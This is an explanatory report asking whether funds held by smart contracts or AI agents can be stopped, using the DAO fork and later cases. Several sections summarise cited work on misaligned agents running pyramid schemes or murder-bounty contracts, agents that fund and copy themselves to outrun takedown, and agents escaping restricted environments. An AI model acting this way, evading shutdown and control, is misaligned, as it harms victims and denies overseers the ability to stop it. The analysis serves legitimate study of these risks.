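# Can Funds Controlled by Code Be Made Unstoppable? The DAO Hard Fork, Later Interventions and AI Agents That Hold Crypto

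## How code comes to control money, and what "unstoppable" could mean

A blockchain is a ledger that many computers keep in identical copies, with no bank or other company in charge of a master record. Ethereum, the main one in this report, records balances of its own currency, ether. It also stores smart contracts, which are programs that can hold ether and pay it out by their own rules, without a person having to process the payment. Some researchers and builders therefore argue that once nobody can change a contract's code, nobody can override what happens to its funds. They extend the claim to AI agents (software that uses an AI model to choose and carry out actions, here including payments) that have their own keys to their own money.

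Nearly every argument about the claim refers to what happened to The DAO, an investment fund made up of smart contracts on Ethereum. In the spring of 2016 it raised 12.7 million ether, worth about $150 million at the time, according to the video history *The DAO hack* (Junion, 2021). In June an attacker used a flaw in its code to drain more than 3.6 million ether into an offshoot contract, where a built-in waiting period held the money for weeks. In July most of the network switched to new software that moved about 12 million ether, including the stolen ether, into a refund contract, as Ethereum's co-founder Buterin (2016) reported in *Hard Fork Completed*. A minority refused to switch and kept the old ledger running as Ethereum Classic.

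Whether that episode refutes the claim depends on what "unstoppable" means, and to settle that one has to know how a payment comes about.

### Accounts and keys

Ethereum has two kinds of account. The ordinary kind has a private key, a secret number written as 64 hexadecimal characters. The owner uses the key to sign payments, and anyone can check that a signature came from the right key without learning the key. The ethereum.org page *Ethereum accounts* states, "You never really hold cryptocurrency, you hold private keys". The ether always stays on the ledger, so anyone who has a copy of the key can spend the balance, and nobody can spend it if every copy is lost.

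The signature check does not test who or what produced the signature, so a program can hold a key as well as a person can. Opening an account also requires no registration or identification, which Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, list among the features that make cryptocurrency relevant to AI. An AI agent therefore needs only a key and an account to have its own money.

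The other kind of account is a smart contract. It has no private key, and its code alone determines when ether leaves it. Once the code is on the ledger, the code at that address cannot change, although the balance and stored data can. Builders who want to keep control have to write it into the code from the start, for instance by giving an administrator key special powers or by adding an upgrade function that forwards each request to a newer program. A contract with neither is called immutable because nobody can change it through the network's ordinary rules.

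A contract cannot act until a transaction reaches it, and the chain of events always begins with a transaction signed with somebody's key. A contract that releases 10 ether a month to a supplier will keep doing so for as long as Ethereum runs, provided someone sends the monthly request.

### One payment, from signature to final block

Suppose an agent owes a supplier 5 ether. Its software writes a transaction containing the recipient, the amount and a fee, and signs it with the agent's key. It then sends the transaction to a node, a computer running Ethereum's software. The node checks that the signature matches the account and that the account holds enough ether. If so, the node adds the transaction to its list of pending transactions and passes it on to other nodes, which do the same.

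Validators then propose and vote on new blocks of transactions. Each has deposited 32 ether as a stake, which the protocol can destroy if the validator cheats. In every twelve-second slot, the protocol picks one validator at random to propose a block. That validator takes pending payments, which carry a fee as an incentive to include them, runs them, and publishes the result. The other nodes rerun every transaction in the block themselves. If the block follows the rules, a randomly chosen committee of validators votes for it, and the supplier's balance is 5 ether higher.

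The payment is not yet final. Thirty-two slots make an epoch, which lasts 6.4 minutes, and the first block of each epoch is a checkpoint. When validators with at least two-thirds of all staked ether have voted for a link between two successive checkpoints, the earlier one becomes final along with everything before it. For the agent's payment, this takes roughly a quarter of an hour. According to the ethereum.org page *Proof-of-stake (PoS)*, undoing a final block would mean losing at least one-third of the total stake. This is because two conflicting checkpoints would each need votes from two-thirds of the stake. Those shares add up to four-thirds, so at least one-third of the stake must have voted for both checkpoints, and the protocol destroys stake that does so.

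Ethereum has worked like this since September 2022. In 2016 it still ran on proof of work, in which miners used computing power to produce blocks and no vote made a block final.

Nodes decide whether a block is valid, using rules in software that thousands of people have chosen to install. Validators, despite their name, "don't really validate anything", according to eth2book.info's *Technical Overview*. They choose which valid payments go into a block and in what order. Anyone can run a node without staking ether, and ethereum.org's *Run a node* says that these non-staking nodes hold validators to account. If a majority of validators voted for a block that gave them a million newly created ether, every node running the standard software would reject it.

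People can also choose to install different software. Developers write new versions but cannot impose them. *Introduction to Ethereum governance*, also on ethereum.org, describes a standoff in which developers can decline to write a change, node operators can decline to run it, and users can decline to transact on the resulting ledger. Agreement among these groups, reached by talking outside the software, is usually called social consensus. Finality protects a payment against cheating under the current rules, but not against a general decision to run different rules. The people who maintain Ethereum count on this possibility. *Proof-of-stake (PoS)* lists it as an advantage that, if an attacker captured most of the stake, the community could keep building on the honest minority's ledger and forcibly remove the attacker's stake.

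### Forks, edits and rollbacks on a ledger of three accounts

There are several ways to change an outcome after the fact, and writers on the subject often confuse them. A toy ledger helps distinguish them. After block 1, a contract called Vault holds 100 coins, an attacker called Thief holds none, and a bystander called Carol holds 20. In block 2, Thief exploits a bug in Vault and takes 60 coins. In block 3, Carol, unaware of the theft, pays 5 coins into Vault.

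| | Vault | Thief | Carol |
|---|---|---|---|
| After block 1, before the theft | 100 | 0 | 20 |
| After block 3, if nobody intervenes | 45 | 60 | 15 |
| Soft fork against Thief's address | 45 | 60, unspendable | 15 |
| Hard fork with an irregular state change | 105 | 0 | 15 |
| Rollback to block 1 | 100 | 0 | 20 |

A soft fork tightens the rules in a way that old software still accepts. Here the new rule is that no block may contain a payment from Thief's address. Blocks without Thief's payments are also valid under the old rules, so the soft fork works if most block producers enforce it. It doesn't return any money to Vault, and Thief can spend again if the block producers stop enforcing the rule.

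A hard fork changes the rules to allow something that old software rejects, so everybody has to choose which version to run. Most hard forks add features and don't change anyone's balance. If some people keep running the old version, the ledger splits into two ledgers that both continue, and Carol has 15 coins on each.

An irregular state change is an edit to balances or code that developers write into the software itself, with no transaction to authorise it. In the toy case, the edit would move 60 coins from Thief to Vault at the start of block 4. Nodes running the old software would reject that block because the coins left an account without a signature, so such an edit needs a hard fork. Blocks 1 to 3, including the theft, stay on record, and Carol's payment stands. If anybody still runs the old ledger, Thief keeps 60 coins there, whatever their market price.

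The 2016 fork was of this kind. The technical record, *EIP-779* (Detrio, 2017), lists the accounts whose ether the new software moved at the start of block 1,920,000, and notes that the fork did not change the transaction format, the block structure or the instruction set for contracts. The fork removed no earlier blocks, so Junion's description of it as an attempt to rewrite history and undo every transaction in the hack is too loose.

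In a rollback, people discard blocks 2 and 3 and start again from block 1. Thief then has nothing and Vault has its coins back, but Carol's payment is also undone. If Vault had already given her something in return, she now has both that and her 5 coins. On a busy network, a rollback would undo a great many payments like Carol's. *The Ethereum ‘rollback’ idea was a joke*, a Blockworks opinion piece about the $1.5 billion theft from the exchange Bybit, points out that Ethereum has never done this.

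Cronos, a smaller network associated with the company Crypto.com, rolled back its ledger in August 2026. An attacker had pushed up the price of collateral and borrowed $120.4 million against it. The validators halted the network and discarded 10,961 blocks, nearly two hours of everyone's transactions, according to The Block's *Cronos says $9.2 million remains unrecovered after Tectonic exploit, chain rollback* (2026). This reversed about $111.2 million of the damage. The remaining $9.19 million had already moved to other networks, which Cronos's validators don't control. The same limit applies to every row of the table. If Thief had moved 10 coins' worth of value to another blockchain before anyone noticed, no change to this ledger would bring it back.

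### Where an AI agent keeps its key

To the network, an agent's signature looks like any other. The differences lie in where the key sits, and there are three common arrangements.

An agent can use a company's wallet service. The company keeps the key, or a part of it needed to sign transactions. The agent sends a request, and the company's systems sign if it meets the company's rules. The company can refuse to sign, and a court can order it to do so.

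An agent can run on a rented server that also stores the key, so no company has to approve each payment. But the person who set the agent up can keep a copy of the key, an intruder can steal one, and the hosting firm can switch the server off.

The claim is strongest when the agent's key is kept in a trusted execution environment (TEE), a sealed part of a processor that can hold keys and run code while preventing the machine's owner from reading or altering either. The agent's program creates the key inside the TEE and never lets it out, so if the TEE works as intended, no human has ever had a copy. Allen and colleagues credit such trusted computing with preventing tampering and leaks of secrets, though "with important provisos". They name availability as a particular strength of blockchains, which run on many machines at once. A TEE is part of a single machine, which its owner can switch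 off. If the only copy of the key was inside, the agent's money stays on the ledger at an address for which nobody can sign again.

An agent's operator can combine any of these arrangements with a contract that holds the money and lets the agent's key order payments, perhaps up to a daily limit. The money and the agent then no longer share a single point of failure, and someone who captures the key may get only one day's limit.

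### Five claims in one word

The website of Ethereum Classic, the ledger of those who refused the 2016 fork, recalls that Ethereum's own site once carried the phrase "Build Unstoppable Applications". It defines unstoppability, as a partisan of the idea would, to mean that contract code has the final say over transactions and that courts and other outside forces have none. Allen and colleagues use the same word in a warning, when they list "unstoppable autonomous agents" among the dangers of combining AI with cryptocurrency. Ethereum Classic's definition is about the outcome of transactions, whereas the warning is about a program that keeps running. Either could be true without the other, and the definition about outcomes itself covers several different things. It is better to judge five claims separately:

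1. Nobody can block a payment. One unwilling validator only costs the payer a twelve-second slot, since another validator proposes the next block. The claim fails if enough of them can keep a payment out for good.
2. Nobody can freeze a balance. This fails if the money stays at its address but the holder cannot spend it, like Thief's 60 coins under the soft fork. The companies that issue the largest stablecoins, tokens that aim at a fixed price of usually one dollar, can do this with their own tokens.
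3. Nobody can seize a balance. An irregular state change is one way to do it. Another is to get hold of the key, which requires no change to the network at all.
4. Nobody can reverse a past payment. This means cancelling the payment itself, as a rollback does. Taking the same sum back later is seizure.
5. Nobody can shut down the agent that gives the orders. Here the ledger hardly comes into it. What counts is who controls the computer, the electricity and the AI model.

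On these definitions, Ethereum's users seized funds in 2016 but reversed no transactions. The fifth claim can be true without the rest, or the rest without it. If an agent's only key is in a TEE and the machine's owner turns the machine off, the balance is effectively frozen, although nobody has changed the ledger. If the agent had already put its money into the contract that pays a supplier 10 ether a month, switching the agent off would not affect the supplier, who can send the monthly request without it.

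The number of people who have to cooperate also varies. A wallet company can by itself stop a customer's agent in an afternoon. A soft fork requires the cooperation of most of a network's block producers, and an irregular state change requires the agreement of nearly everyone whose acceptance gives the ledger its value. People who call such funds unstoppable usually mean that this last kind of agreement is too hard to reach for anyone to count on it, not that it is impossible.

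## The case that such funds cannot be stopped

The promise of unstoppable code is older than the AI agents that people now attach to it. In 2015 and 2016, when Ethereum was new, it promised on its website that smart contracts would follow their code to the letter, "without any possibility of downtime, censorship, fraud or third party interference". It also suggested moving funds "in accordance with instructions given long in the past", as in a will. niepelt.ch's *Ethereum* preserves this text, as does WeUseCoins' buyers' guide *What Is Ether?*, which also includes the slogan "Build unstoppable applications", recalled on Ethereum Classic's website.

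The founders of The DAO used stronger language, writing on their front page that the fund would operate "solely with the steadfast iron will of unstoppable code". Gerard quotes this line in *The DAO*, an excerpt from a book hostile to cryptocurrency, from a copy of the page dated 22 June 2016, five days after the theft. DuPont (2017) is more careful in *Algorithmic Governance*, a history of the fund, reporting that the people behind it expected a new kind of social order to grow out of contracts on a "potentially unstoppable" blockchain.

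None of them meant that people would have no say over the money. The DAO's members voted on which projects to fund, with votes weighted by the tokens they held. DAO Wiki, the project's own reference site, lists among the fund's advantages that it was "immutable code-wise" and that token holders controlled all the money from the first day. The founders promised protection from outsiders, so that no bank or government would be able to hold back a payment the members had approved.

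In the recent version of the argument, an AI agent controls the fund instead of the members. The ledger still protects the money from outsiders, but those outsiders may now include every human, even the person who set up the agent.

### Four properties of blockchains, and what an agent could do with them

Marino and Juels (2025, revised 2026) give the fullest statement of this version in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors of AI Harm*. Marino, at the University of Cambridge, and Juels, at Cornell Tech, wrote the paper as a warning. They start from four properties of blockchains.

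Marino and Juels call the first property sovereignty. A government can order a bank to freeze a customer's account, but on a blockchain no institution stands between the owner and the money, so the government has nobody to order. They conclude that accounts "generally cannot be frozen" and that nobody can halt a transaction.

Marino and Juels use "immutability" to cover the record of payments as well as the code of contracts. They mention an agent named Lobstar Wilde, which mistakenly sent someone tokens worth $450,000 instead of a tip of $100 worth of SOL, the currency of the Solana network. A bank can often reverse a mistaken transfer, but on a blockchain the sender normally has to hope that the recipient returns the money.

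A pseudonymous ledger shows everyone the addresses and amounts, but not who controls each address. Investigators often learn a name only when the holder exchanges cryptocurrency for ordinary money at a business that checks identities. They may also be unable to tell whether an address belongs to a person or an AI agent.

Trustless transactions let two parties do business without trusting each other, because the contract pays as soon as its conditions are met. Allen and colleagues show how far this could go with a contract that offers a bounty for vandalising the Washington Monument. The vandal sends the contract a sealed message containing a detail that only the culprit could know in advance, such as "red balloon". He then flies a red balloon from the monument, waits for the news reports and unseals the message. The contract uses an AI model to check whether the reports mention a red balloon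 and, if they do, pays him without either side having to know who the other is.

Marino and Juels argue that these properties open three new routes to harm once an agent can use them: autonomy, anonymity and automaticity. They illustrate all three with one imaginary case. A person gives an agent some cryptocurrency and tells it to increase its holdings however it sees fit. The agent, which may be misaligned (pursuing goals its makers did not intend), writes a smart contract that runs a pyramid scheme, and people begin to pay in.

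Autonomy, in their sense, means that nobody can intervene. Nobody can delete the contract from the ledger. While the agent is running, it can keep collecting the proceeds and spend them on other harmful projects. If somebody switches the agent off, the contract remains and may go on attracting victims.

Because agents can be anonymous, investigators who find the contract may not be able to trace it to the agent that wrote it. They then do not know what to switch off, and the agent can publish more contracts like it. Nobody can count how many other agents are doing the same.

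Automaticity lets the agent recruit people. In the last part of the story, the agent uses its profits to bet on a prediction market that certain politicians will die, then publishes a contract offering a bounty for killing them. A killer does not need to trust the agent, or even know that it is an agent, because the contract guarantees the payment. The contract could pay the bounty long after the agent is gone.

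The story is hypothetical throughout. Its most convincing part is the contract that keeps running after its author is gone, since switching off an agent does not affect code already on the ledger. The bounty is less convincing because a contract cannot detect a politician's death on its own. It depends on an oracle, a service that supplies contracts with outside facts. Allen and colleagues point out that an oracle that uses an AI model could refuse requests that look criminal, but that someone could also set up a rogue oracle that refuses nothing. The pyramid scheme is also less convincing. It can pay out only what new victims put in, so a public warning might cut off its money without any change to the ledger.

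### What Marino and Juels concede

Under the heading "Alternate views", Marino and Juels accept that the properties they rely on have gaps. Exchanges, which swap cryptocurrency for ordinary money, can identify customers or turn them away. Stablecoin issuers can freeze their tokens, and some contracts contain "escape hatches" that let somebody alter or stop them. Marino and Juels also note that a rollback has happened "at least once on Ethereum", evidently meaning the 2016 fork, though that was strictly an irregular state change rather than a rollback. Earlier in the paper they write that when an agent steals from a contract, no entity has the power to undo it. But Ethereum's users took back the proceeds of a theft from a contract in 2016, although that thief was presumably human.

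They say these gaps, where they exist, would make the harms milder, and that many of their proposed defences depend on the gaps. They also expect agents to learn ways around them. An agent could choose an exchange in a country with no rules, or a stablecoin whose issuer makes few checks. It could also pass its money through a mixer, a service that pools many people's payments to hide where each one came from.

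Stablecoins are the hardest problem for the argument. Marino and Juels suggest that an agent may have less need of exchanges as more suppliers accept stablecoins directly, and they describe x402, a payment standard that lets websites charge agents in stablecoins. But an agent that avoids exchanges this way keeps its money in a form that one company, the issuer, can freeze. Marino and Juels reply that money launderers still like stablecoins, which suggests that the power to freeze has limits. Launderers' use of stablecoins does suggest that issuers miss a lot of illicit money, but it doesn't show that an issuer would fail to freeze an address once somebody had pointed it out.

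Some of their proposed defences would work only if the builder of the agent or contract cooperated. These include spending limits, wallets that need a human's signature as well as the agent's, and kill switches in contracts. A careful company could install all of these, but an agent that set out to run a pyramid scheme would presumably omit the kill switch.

### Agents that pay for their own running

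The agent itself in the pyramid scheme may well be easy to switch off, if anyone can find it. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) describe in *Self-Sovereign Agent* how an agent might overcome this weakness too. They define a self-sovereign agent as a persistent AI system that obtains and spends the resources it needs to keep running, and plans and acts online, without continuing human help. They expect such agents to develop through four levels.

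At level 1, a person supplies the accounts, computing and money, and can stop the agent by closing the program. An agent at level 2 has its own funds and covers its own costs. Qu and colleagues write this condition as E[R] ≥ C_op, where E[R] is the agent's expected revenue over some period and C_op is the total it spends over the same period on AI models, other tools, rented servers, transaction fees and failed attempts. An agent that meets the condition needs no sponsor, but it still runs in one place, so anyone who shuts down its server stops it, however much money it has.

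At level 3 the agent rents more servers and starts copies of itself. The lineage survives if new copies start working faster than other people shut them down (λ_spawn > λ_takedown). At level 4 the agent also rewrites its own strategies and code when a website changes its rules or a source of income ends.

Cryptocurrency becomes important at level 2 because banks check their customers' identity, and an agent has no legal identity. A cryptocurrency wallet, the software that keeps a key and signs with it, requires none. According to Qu and colleagues, such wallets "cannot be disabled at the protocol level". This is true of Ethereum's present rules, which contain no instruction for switching an account off, but a soft fork against the agent's address would change the rules to add one for that account. The claim also applies to the wallet, not to everything in it. If a stablecoin issuer freezes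 the agent's balance, the agent's key still works but can't move those stablecoins.

Qu and colleagues admit that fully self-sovereign agents do not exist yet, mainly because agents cannot reliably earn enough to support themselves. They answer the objection that cloud companies and governments will prevent such agents by arguing that central control "affects prevalence, not existence", since an agent can spread its copies over many companies and countries. That is a fair answer to the claim that no such agent could survive anywhere. The question about funds is whether a particular agent would keep its money after people have found its address, and the agent's chances of surviving somewhere are little help in answering it.

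Their account of how the copies might share money weakens the case further. Each copy could have its own wallet, which the developer could not access. All the copies could instead share one wallet with the developer, who could then stop them by withdrawing the funds. As a compromise, each copy could keep a private wallet and pay part of its surplus, as a kind of tax, into a wallet it shares with the developer. Qu and colleagues expect the two arrangements that pay the developer to appear first, because most builders want a return. If they are right, early agents of this kind will often have someone behind them who profits and whom a court could pursue.

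In a survey from the Initiative for CryptoCurrencies and Contracts (IC3), a research group, Allen and colleagues describe the most extreme case, "unstoppable autonomous agents", which they define as autonomous agents that cannot be shut down. Somebody might release one on purpose, or an agent built to provide a service might escape its restricted environment and copy itself. An agent can meet this definition without having a cryptocurrency wallet. Allen and colleagues assume in their definition that nobody can shut the agent down, so the definition is not evidence that such agents are possible.

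The survey is more useful on why ordinary remedies might fail. The operator of a normal platform can suspend an agent that misbehaves or reverse a fraudulent payment, but no operator has that power on a decentralised network. Financial regulation mostly applies to businesses that convert ordinary money to cryptocurrency and back, and an agent with its own keys can pay other agents without using one. Allen and colleagues write that if no human directs those payments, it is unclear whom the authorities would pursue. They therefore ask how anyone could detect and shut down such agents on systems where "no single party has the authority or ability to intervene", a wording that does not rule out intervention by many parties acting together.

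### Those who warn and those who want to build

The writers discussed so far regard unstoppable agents as a danger. Marino and Juels call for research into preventing the harms they describe, and Allen and colleagues want to know which threats are realistic. Qu and colleagues say they do not advocate building self-sovereign agents. They propose legal powers to freeze or seize an agent's funds, but do not explain how anyone would do this to a wallet that nobody can disable.

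Others want agents to have the independence that these writers fear. *The Agent Economy* (2026) objects that today's agents "cannot own assets, enter binding agreements, or receive payments directly". It proposes putting agents on blockchains, where they could operate as "economic peers to humans".

*Afterlife Delegation Protocol* (Hu and Long, 2026) returns to the example of a will that Ethereum's website offered a decade earlier. In its design, a person writes instructions for an agent while alive. Once witnesses have confirmed the death, the agent receives money and carries out the instructions indefinitely, "overridable by no custodian", so no relative, court or company could rewrite them. The work is speculative design, a way of studying a possible future by making objects from it. Volunteers have drafted wills on a working website, but Hu and Long activate none of them. They leave open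 whether such agents would be good, and their design includes a way to terminate the agent if its owner agreed to one before dying.

*Agent Inheritance Protocol* (Hu and Fangting, 2026) treats the same kind of permanence as a problem to solve. An agent whose owner dies keeps running until it can no longer pay its costs, and anyone can restart it by sending it money, even decades later. Hu and Fangting imagine an Ethereum standard, dated 2035, that would require every agent to have a human owner and a named heir. They then play the standard's attackers, and end with an agent that poses as a human heir and inherits itself.

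Hu and Fangting also use The DAO fork to show how much it takes to override code, since stopping a single contract "required a contested hard fork of the entire network". Anyone who holds that such funds cannot be stopped could adopt this reading, although many people cite the fork to prove that code can be overridden. The description is a little loose, because the fork mainly took the ether out of the contract rather than halting it. But the comparison with a bank, which can freeze an account after one court order, is strong.

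Later in the paper they go further, writing that the state can exterminate a dangerous animal as a last resort, but that on an immutable blockchain this last resort "does not exist". Their own account of 2016 contradicts this, because a remedy does exist, although it takes a contested hard fork and is very disruptive. They also list ways to contain an agent that nobody can destroy, which they call quarantine. Stablecoin issuers can freeze its balances, oracles can deny it service, and websites can remove the pages through which people reach it.

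Critics and enthusiasts thus agree about the facts but not about whether to welcome them. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, partly because the sources overlap. Juels co-wrote the warning and co-edited the IC3 survey, and Hu is an author of both design papers. Neither Marino and Juels nor Qu and colleagues report a case in which people tried to stop an agent's funds and failed. They reason from how blockchains normally work, so their conclusion depends on whether a network would keep to its normal rules when many of its users wanted an exception.

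### The argument in five premises

Put together from these sources, the strongest version of the argument runs as follows:

1. Ether leaves an ordinary account only with a signature from the account's key, and leaves a contract only as the contract's code allows.
2. Only the agent has the key, and nobody can change the contract's code through the network's ordinary rules.
3. The people who run the network will go on treating the agent's account and contracts like any others.
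4. The agent can earn, hold and spend its money without depending on a company that could refuse or freeze it.
5. Nobody can shut down every copy of the agent.

If the first four premises are true, nobody can block or reverse the agent's payments, or freeze or seize its balance. If the fifth is also true, nobody can stop the agent from giving new orders.

**The 2016 fork puts premise 3 in doubt.** The new software made an exception for the accounts on its list. Nobody who took part had the attacker's key or found a hidden way to change the contract that held the stolen ether. Of the other gaps that Marino and Juels concede, escape hatches in contracts affect premise 2, while stablecoin issuers and exchanges affect premise 4.

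A defender can answer by weakening premise 3 to the claim that the network will make exceptions too rarely for anyone to count on one. This supports only the more modest conclusion that no judge, developer or former owner acting alone can stop the agent's funds. One fork in 2016 is compatible with this version, and Hu and Fangting's reading of The DAO supports it. But the weaker premise depends on how often people agree to make exceptions, which a single case cannot establish for either side.

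## The case that people can always override the code

The opposite position is that people decide whether a network goes on treating an agent's account like any other. On this view, a blockchain is a record that a community has agreed to follow, and the community can agree to follow a different one. An owner who keeps the key secure can therefore still lose the balance if everyone else acts together.

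### What makes a ledger count

In the toy ledger from the first section, Thief ends up with 60 stolen coins. Suppose everyone except Thief now installs software in which Thief's balance is zero. Thief can keep running the old software, which still shows 60 coins, and Thief's key still produces valid signatures. But Carol's software rejects any payment from Thief, so Thief can't buy anything from her. The coins are worthless because other people no longer agree that they exist, even though nobody has found Thief's key or broken into the contract.

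*Collective intelligence and the blockchain* (Baronchelli, 2021) similarly describes each blockchain as a community and a social experiment "built around social consensus". *Now the Code Runs Itself* (Reijers, Wuisman and colleagues, 2018) gives this idea a firmer basis by borrowing from the legal theorist Hans Kelsen. Kelsen held that a legal rule is valid because a higher rule authorises it. If one traces this chain of authority upward, one reaches the constitution, and then an assumption that people ought to obey it. Kelsen called this assumption, which no law inside the system can supply, the basic norm.

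Reijers and colleagues find the same structure in a blockchain. A payment is valid because it conforms to the protocol, whatever it is for. But the protocol contains no rule that people must follow it, and its users presuppose one. The software can therefore distinguish valid payments from invalid ones, but it can't make anyone treat the result as binding.

Some designers have tried to build the procedure for changing a blockchain's rules into the blockchain itself. Tezos, for example, started with a protocol that lets stakeholders approve amendments, including amendments to the approval procedure. Reijers and colleagues call this on-chain governance and distinguish it from off-chain governance, which includes online debates, informal polls and national laws. In *Governance Of Blockchain Systems*, De Filippi and McMullen draw a related distinction between governance by the infrastructure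 and governance of the infrastructure, and recommend combining on-chain and off-chain methods.

Reijers and colleagues doubt that on-chain rules could ever cover everything. They draw on Kelsen's opponent Carl Schmitt, while distancing themselves from his conclusions and his Nazism. Schmitt argued that rules presuppose a normal situation, and that in an emergency some person has to decide to suspend them. Ethereum's protocol had no way to return the money stolen from The DAO. Many democracies have laws about who may declare an emergency and for how long, but Ethereum had no such procedure, so people made the decision outside the protocol.

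An irregular state change needs no signature, so new software can assign balances however its developers choose. Whoever can get enough people to install that software can therefore change any balance. The computer scientists Singh and Chopra (2018) write in *Violable Contracts and Governance for Blockchain Applications* that the 2016 fork was possible "only because a large fraction of the active participants agreed to it", and that its success undermined the immutability for which people had built blockchains. They add that any response to a failure of the platform itself has to be social. Gerard writes more scornfully that the ledger was supposedly immutable, "so they changed how it was interpreted". This is close to what happened technically, since the old blocks stayed in place.

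Singh and Chopra, like Baronchelli, mistake the fork for a rollback, which affects their view of the harm an override does. They ask whether it would be fair to discard an hour of a whole nation's commerce to save $50 million, and suspect that it would not. Their doubt is a good argument against rollbacks but a weak one against the kind of edit Ethereum's users made, although such an edit may leave bystanders wondering whose balance will be changed next.

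Privacy puts a practical limit on changing "any" balance. Monero and Zcash are blockchains that can hide who paid whom. Their users could change the rules as Ethereum's did, but to take back one thief's coins they would have to know which coins were the thief's. Otherwise they would have only cruder remedies, such as a rollback, that would also affect innocent holders.

### How many people it takes

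"Enough people" could mean a dozen developers or most of a network's users, and scholars disagree about which is nearer the truth.

De Filippi, Mannan and Reijers (2024), in *Blockchain Technology and the Rule of Code*, start from the legal distinction between the rule of law and rule by law. Under the rule of law, the ruler must also obey the law, whereas under rule by law, the ruler uses it to control others without being bound by it. They argue that ordinary online platforms practise rule *by* code, because the company that runs the platform can rewrite the software whenever it likes. A blockchain has the rule *of* code. Its developers and block producers have more influence than others over which rules the network adopts, but once adopted, the rules bind everyone.

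Their article supports both sides of the dispute. They write that no enforcement authority can seize assets held by a smart contract unless the code provides for it. Soon afterwards they cite The DAO as proof that the network's nodes, acting together, can violate the rule of code. The two statements are consistent if the first is about an authority acting alone, such as a court that couldn't override the contract without the nodes' cooperation.

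Angela Walch, a legal scholar, thinks that far fewer people are in charge. In *In Code(rs) We Trust*, Walch (2019) prefers to call blockchains "trust-shifting" rather than the usual "trustless", because users who no longer have to trust a bank have to trust the leading developers instead. One of her examples is an accident in March 2013, when some of Bitcoin's miners had upgraded to a new release and others hadn't, and the two versions began to produce different ledgers. The developers chose which ledger should survive and quickly contacted miners to persuade them to use it. Some miners had to go back to the older version, at considerable cost to themselves, and the network gradually returned to a single ledger.

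Walch's other example is the 2016 fork. Only a very small percentage of ether holders or miners voted in the polls beforehand, yet the developers went ahead, and enough miners installed the new software for the fork to work. She concludes that a small number of developers and miners made the decision for everyone who relied on Ethereum, including people who had never invested in The DAO.

She therefore compares leading developers to fiduciaries, people such as trustees and lawyers who must by law put their clients' interests before their own. Like a trustee, a developer offers an expert service, has power over other people's property, and works for people who mostly can't check the work. AEI's *Are Bitcoin's Programmers Fiduciaries?* supports the last point, observing that most users do not interpret changes to the code, so developers come to hold most of the decision-making power. CLS Blue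 Sky Blog's *Blockchain Developers and Fiduciary Duty* (2019) rejects her legal conclusion. Based on a study of the two most prominent public blockchains, it finds that the role of core developers lacks the structure that would justify fiduciary duties.

That dispute is mainly about what developers owe to users. For whether anyone can override a balance, it matters more that the developers in Walch's examples had to persuade people. A few people may have decided what to propose, and developers could write and recommend the new software, but in both cases the outcome depended on miners who were free to refuse. The low turnout in the 2016 polls is also weaker evidence than it looks. Reijers and colleagues report that 89% of miners supported the fork when the time came to choose, so many who had ignored the polls evidently went along with the result.

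Gerard suspects that self-interest explains the acceptance. He writes that several leading figures at the Ethereum Foundation, the non-profit that pays some of the developers, were curators of The DAO, heavily invested in it, or both. His rule is that code is law "until the whales are in danger of losing money", whales being very large holders. One case can't establish a rule, and people with no money in The DAO also had reasons to want the thief stopped. But if he is partly right, the victims of an AI agent would be more likely to be rescued if they included influential people.

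### Whether people would use the power

Someone who believes in unstoppable funds can accept all this and reply that being able to override a balance is different from being willing to. Ethereum's developers give this reply some support. They often speak of a "social layer", or "layer 0", meaning the community behind the software, as DL News explains. Blockworks' *Don't Overuse Social Consensus, Vitalik Warns* describes social consensus as "the ultimate arbiter" of what the Ethereum network is. In *Vitalik*, a post about the limits of this power, co-founder Buterin (2023) also treats the community as the last line of defence if a bug or an attack makes the voting system fail.

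But in his post he urges people to use the power sparingly. He was writing partly about EigenLayer, which lets validators pledge their staked ether to also secure other services. According to CryptoSlate's *Vitalik Buterin says Ethereum's consensus is 'fragile' and should not be stretched*, he considers such a service low-risk if its complete collapse would hurt only its own validators and users, and high-risk if it would need Ethereum to fork to solve its problems. He says that "we should strongly resist all attempts" to make people expect such help. The Ethereum researcher Justin Drake told DL News that he took the post as an invitation to reconsider when the social layer should step in for applications at all.

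People can choose not to override the code even when they think the victim deserves help. Opponents of the 2016 fork warned that one political exception would make the next easier to demand. Someone who fears this may prefer to let a thief keep the money.

Tornado Cash, a mixer made up of contracts on Ethereum, shows how long funds can keep moving while nobody overrides the code. In August 2022 the US Treasury alleged that North Korean hackers had used it to launder stolen money, and imposed sanctions that made it illegal for Americans to deal with its addresses. According to De Filippi and colleagues, its code repositories were then taken down, police arrested a developer, and prosecutors indicted two founders. Yet the contracts kept working, and users deposited more than $1.9 billion in the first half of 2024. De Filippi and colleagues take this as evidence of how resilient such systems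 are. It is also evidence of restraint, since Ethereum's users could have disabled the contracts by adopting new rules, though the sanctions did not require them to.

Defenders of the override position can correctly answer that they only claimed the power exists, but this concedes a lot. A bank that refuses to freeze an account could have frozen it on its own. When thousands of people share the power, each of them can use it only if most of the others join in. For a victim who wants the money back, their reluctance is as much of an obstacle as the code.

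### What happens to the old ledger

A fork also leaves the attacker's balance untouched on the old ledger if some people keep running it, as they do with Ethereum Classic. Walch discusses such splits as a right of exit. Dissenters can leave with their own ledger, as the founders of Bitcoin Cash and Bitcoin Gold did in 2017.

Myers replies in *“Code Is Law” Shall Be The Whole Of The Law* that once people had to choose between the two versions of Ethereum, those who stayed with the original were choosing which code would count as law, just as the majority were. The original survived because some people wanted it to, and it would have disappeared if they had all lost interest.

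How much money an attacker keeps then depends on what the old coins will buy. When some miners planned in 2022 to keep a rival proof-of-work version of Ethereum going after the switch to proof of stake, Buterin said he didn't expect "another fork" to harm Ethereum significantly (Fortune, 2022). An agent that held stablecoins would probably keep even less than one that held ether. An issuer with one dollar in the bank for each token can't redeem both copies of a token, so the tokens on one of the ledgers would become worthless.

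### Whether people can agree in time

The hardest objection to answer is that a large group may fail to act in time. An attacker can send a payment every twelve seconds, but the community has to notice the theft, agree that it was one, write and test new software, and persuade the exchanges and node operators to adopt it. Walch herself notes that the people who rely on a blockchain have extremely different views about what its developers should do.

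Delay also makes agreement harder to reach. If Thief has sold the 60 coins to Carol by the time the new software is ready, the edit would have to take them from Carol, who paid for them honestly. Singh and Chopra point out that a less greedy attacker could steal a little at a time, making it infeasible to detect and reverse the thefts. An AI agent might do the same, and no single loss would be large enough to justify a fork.

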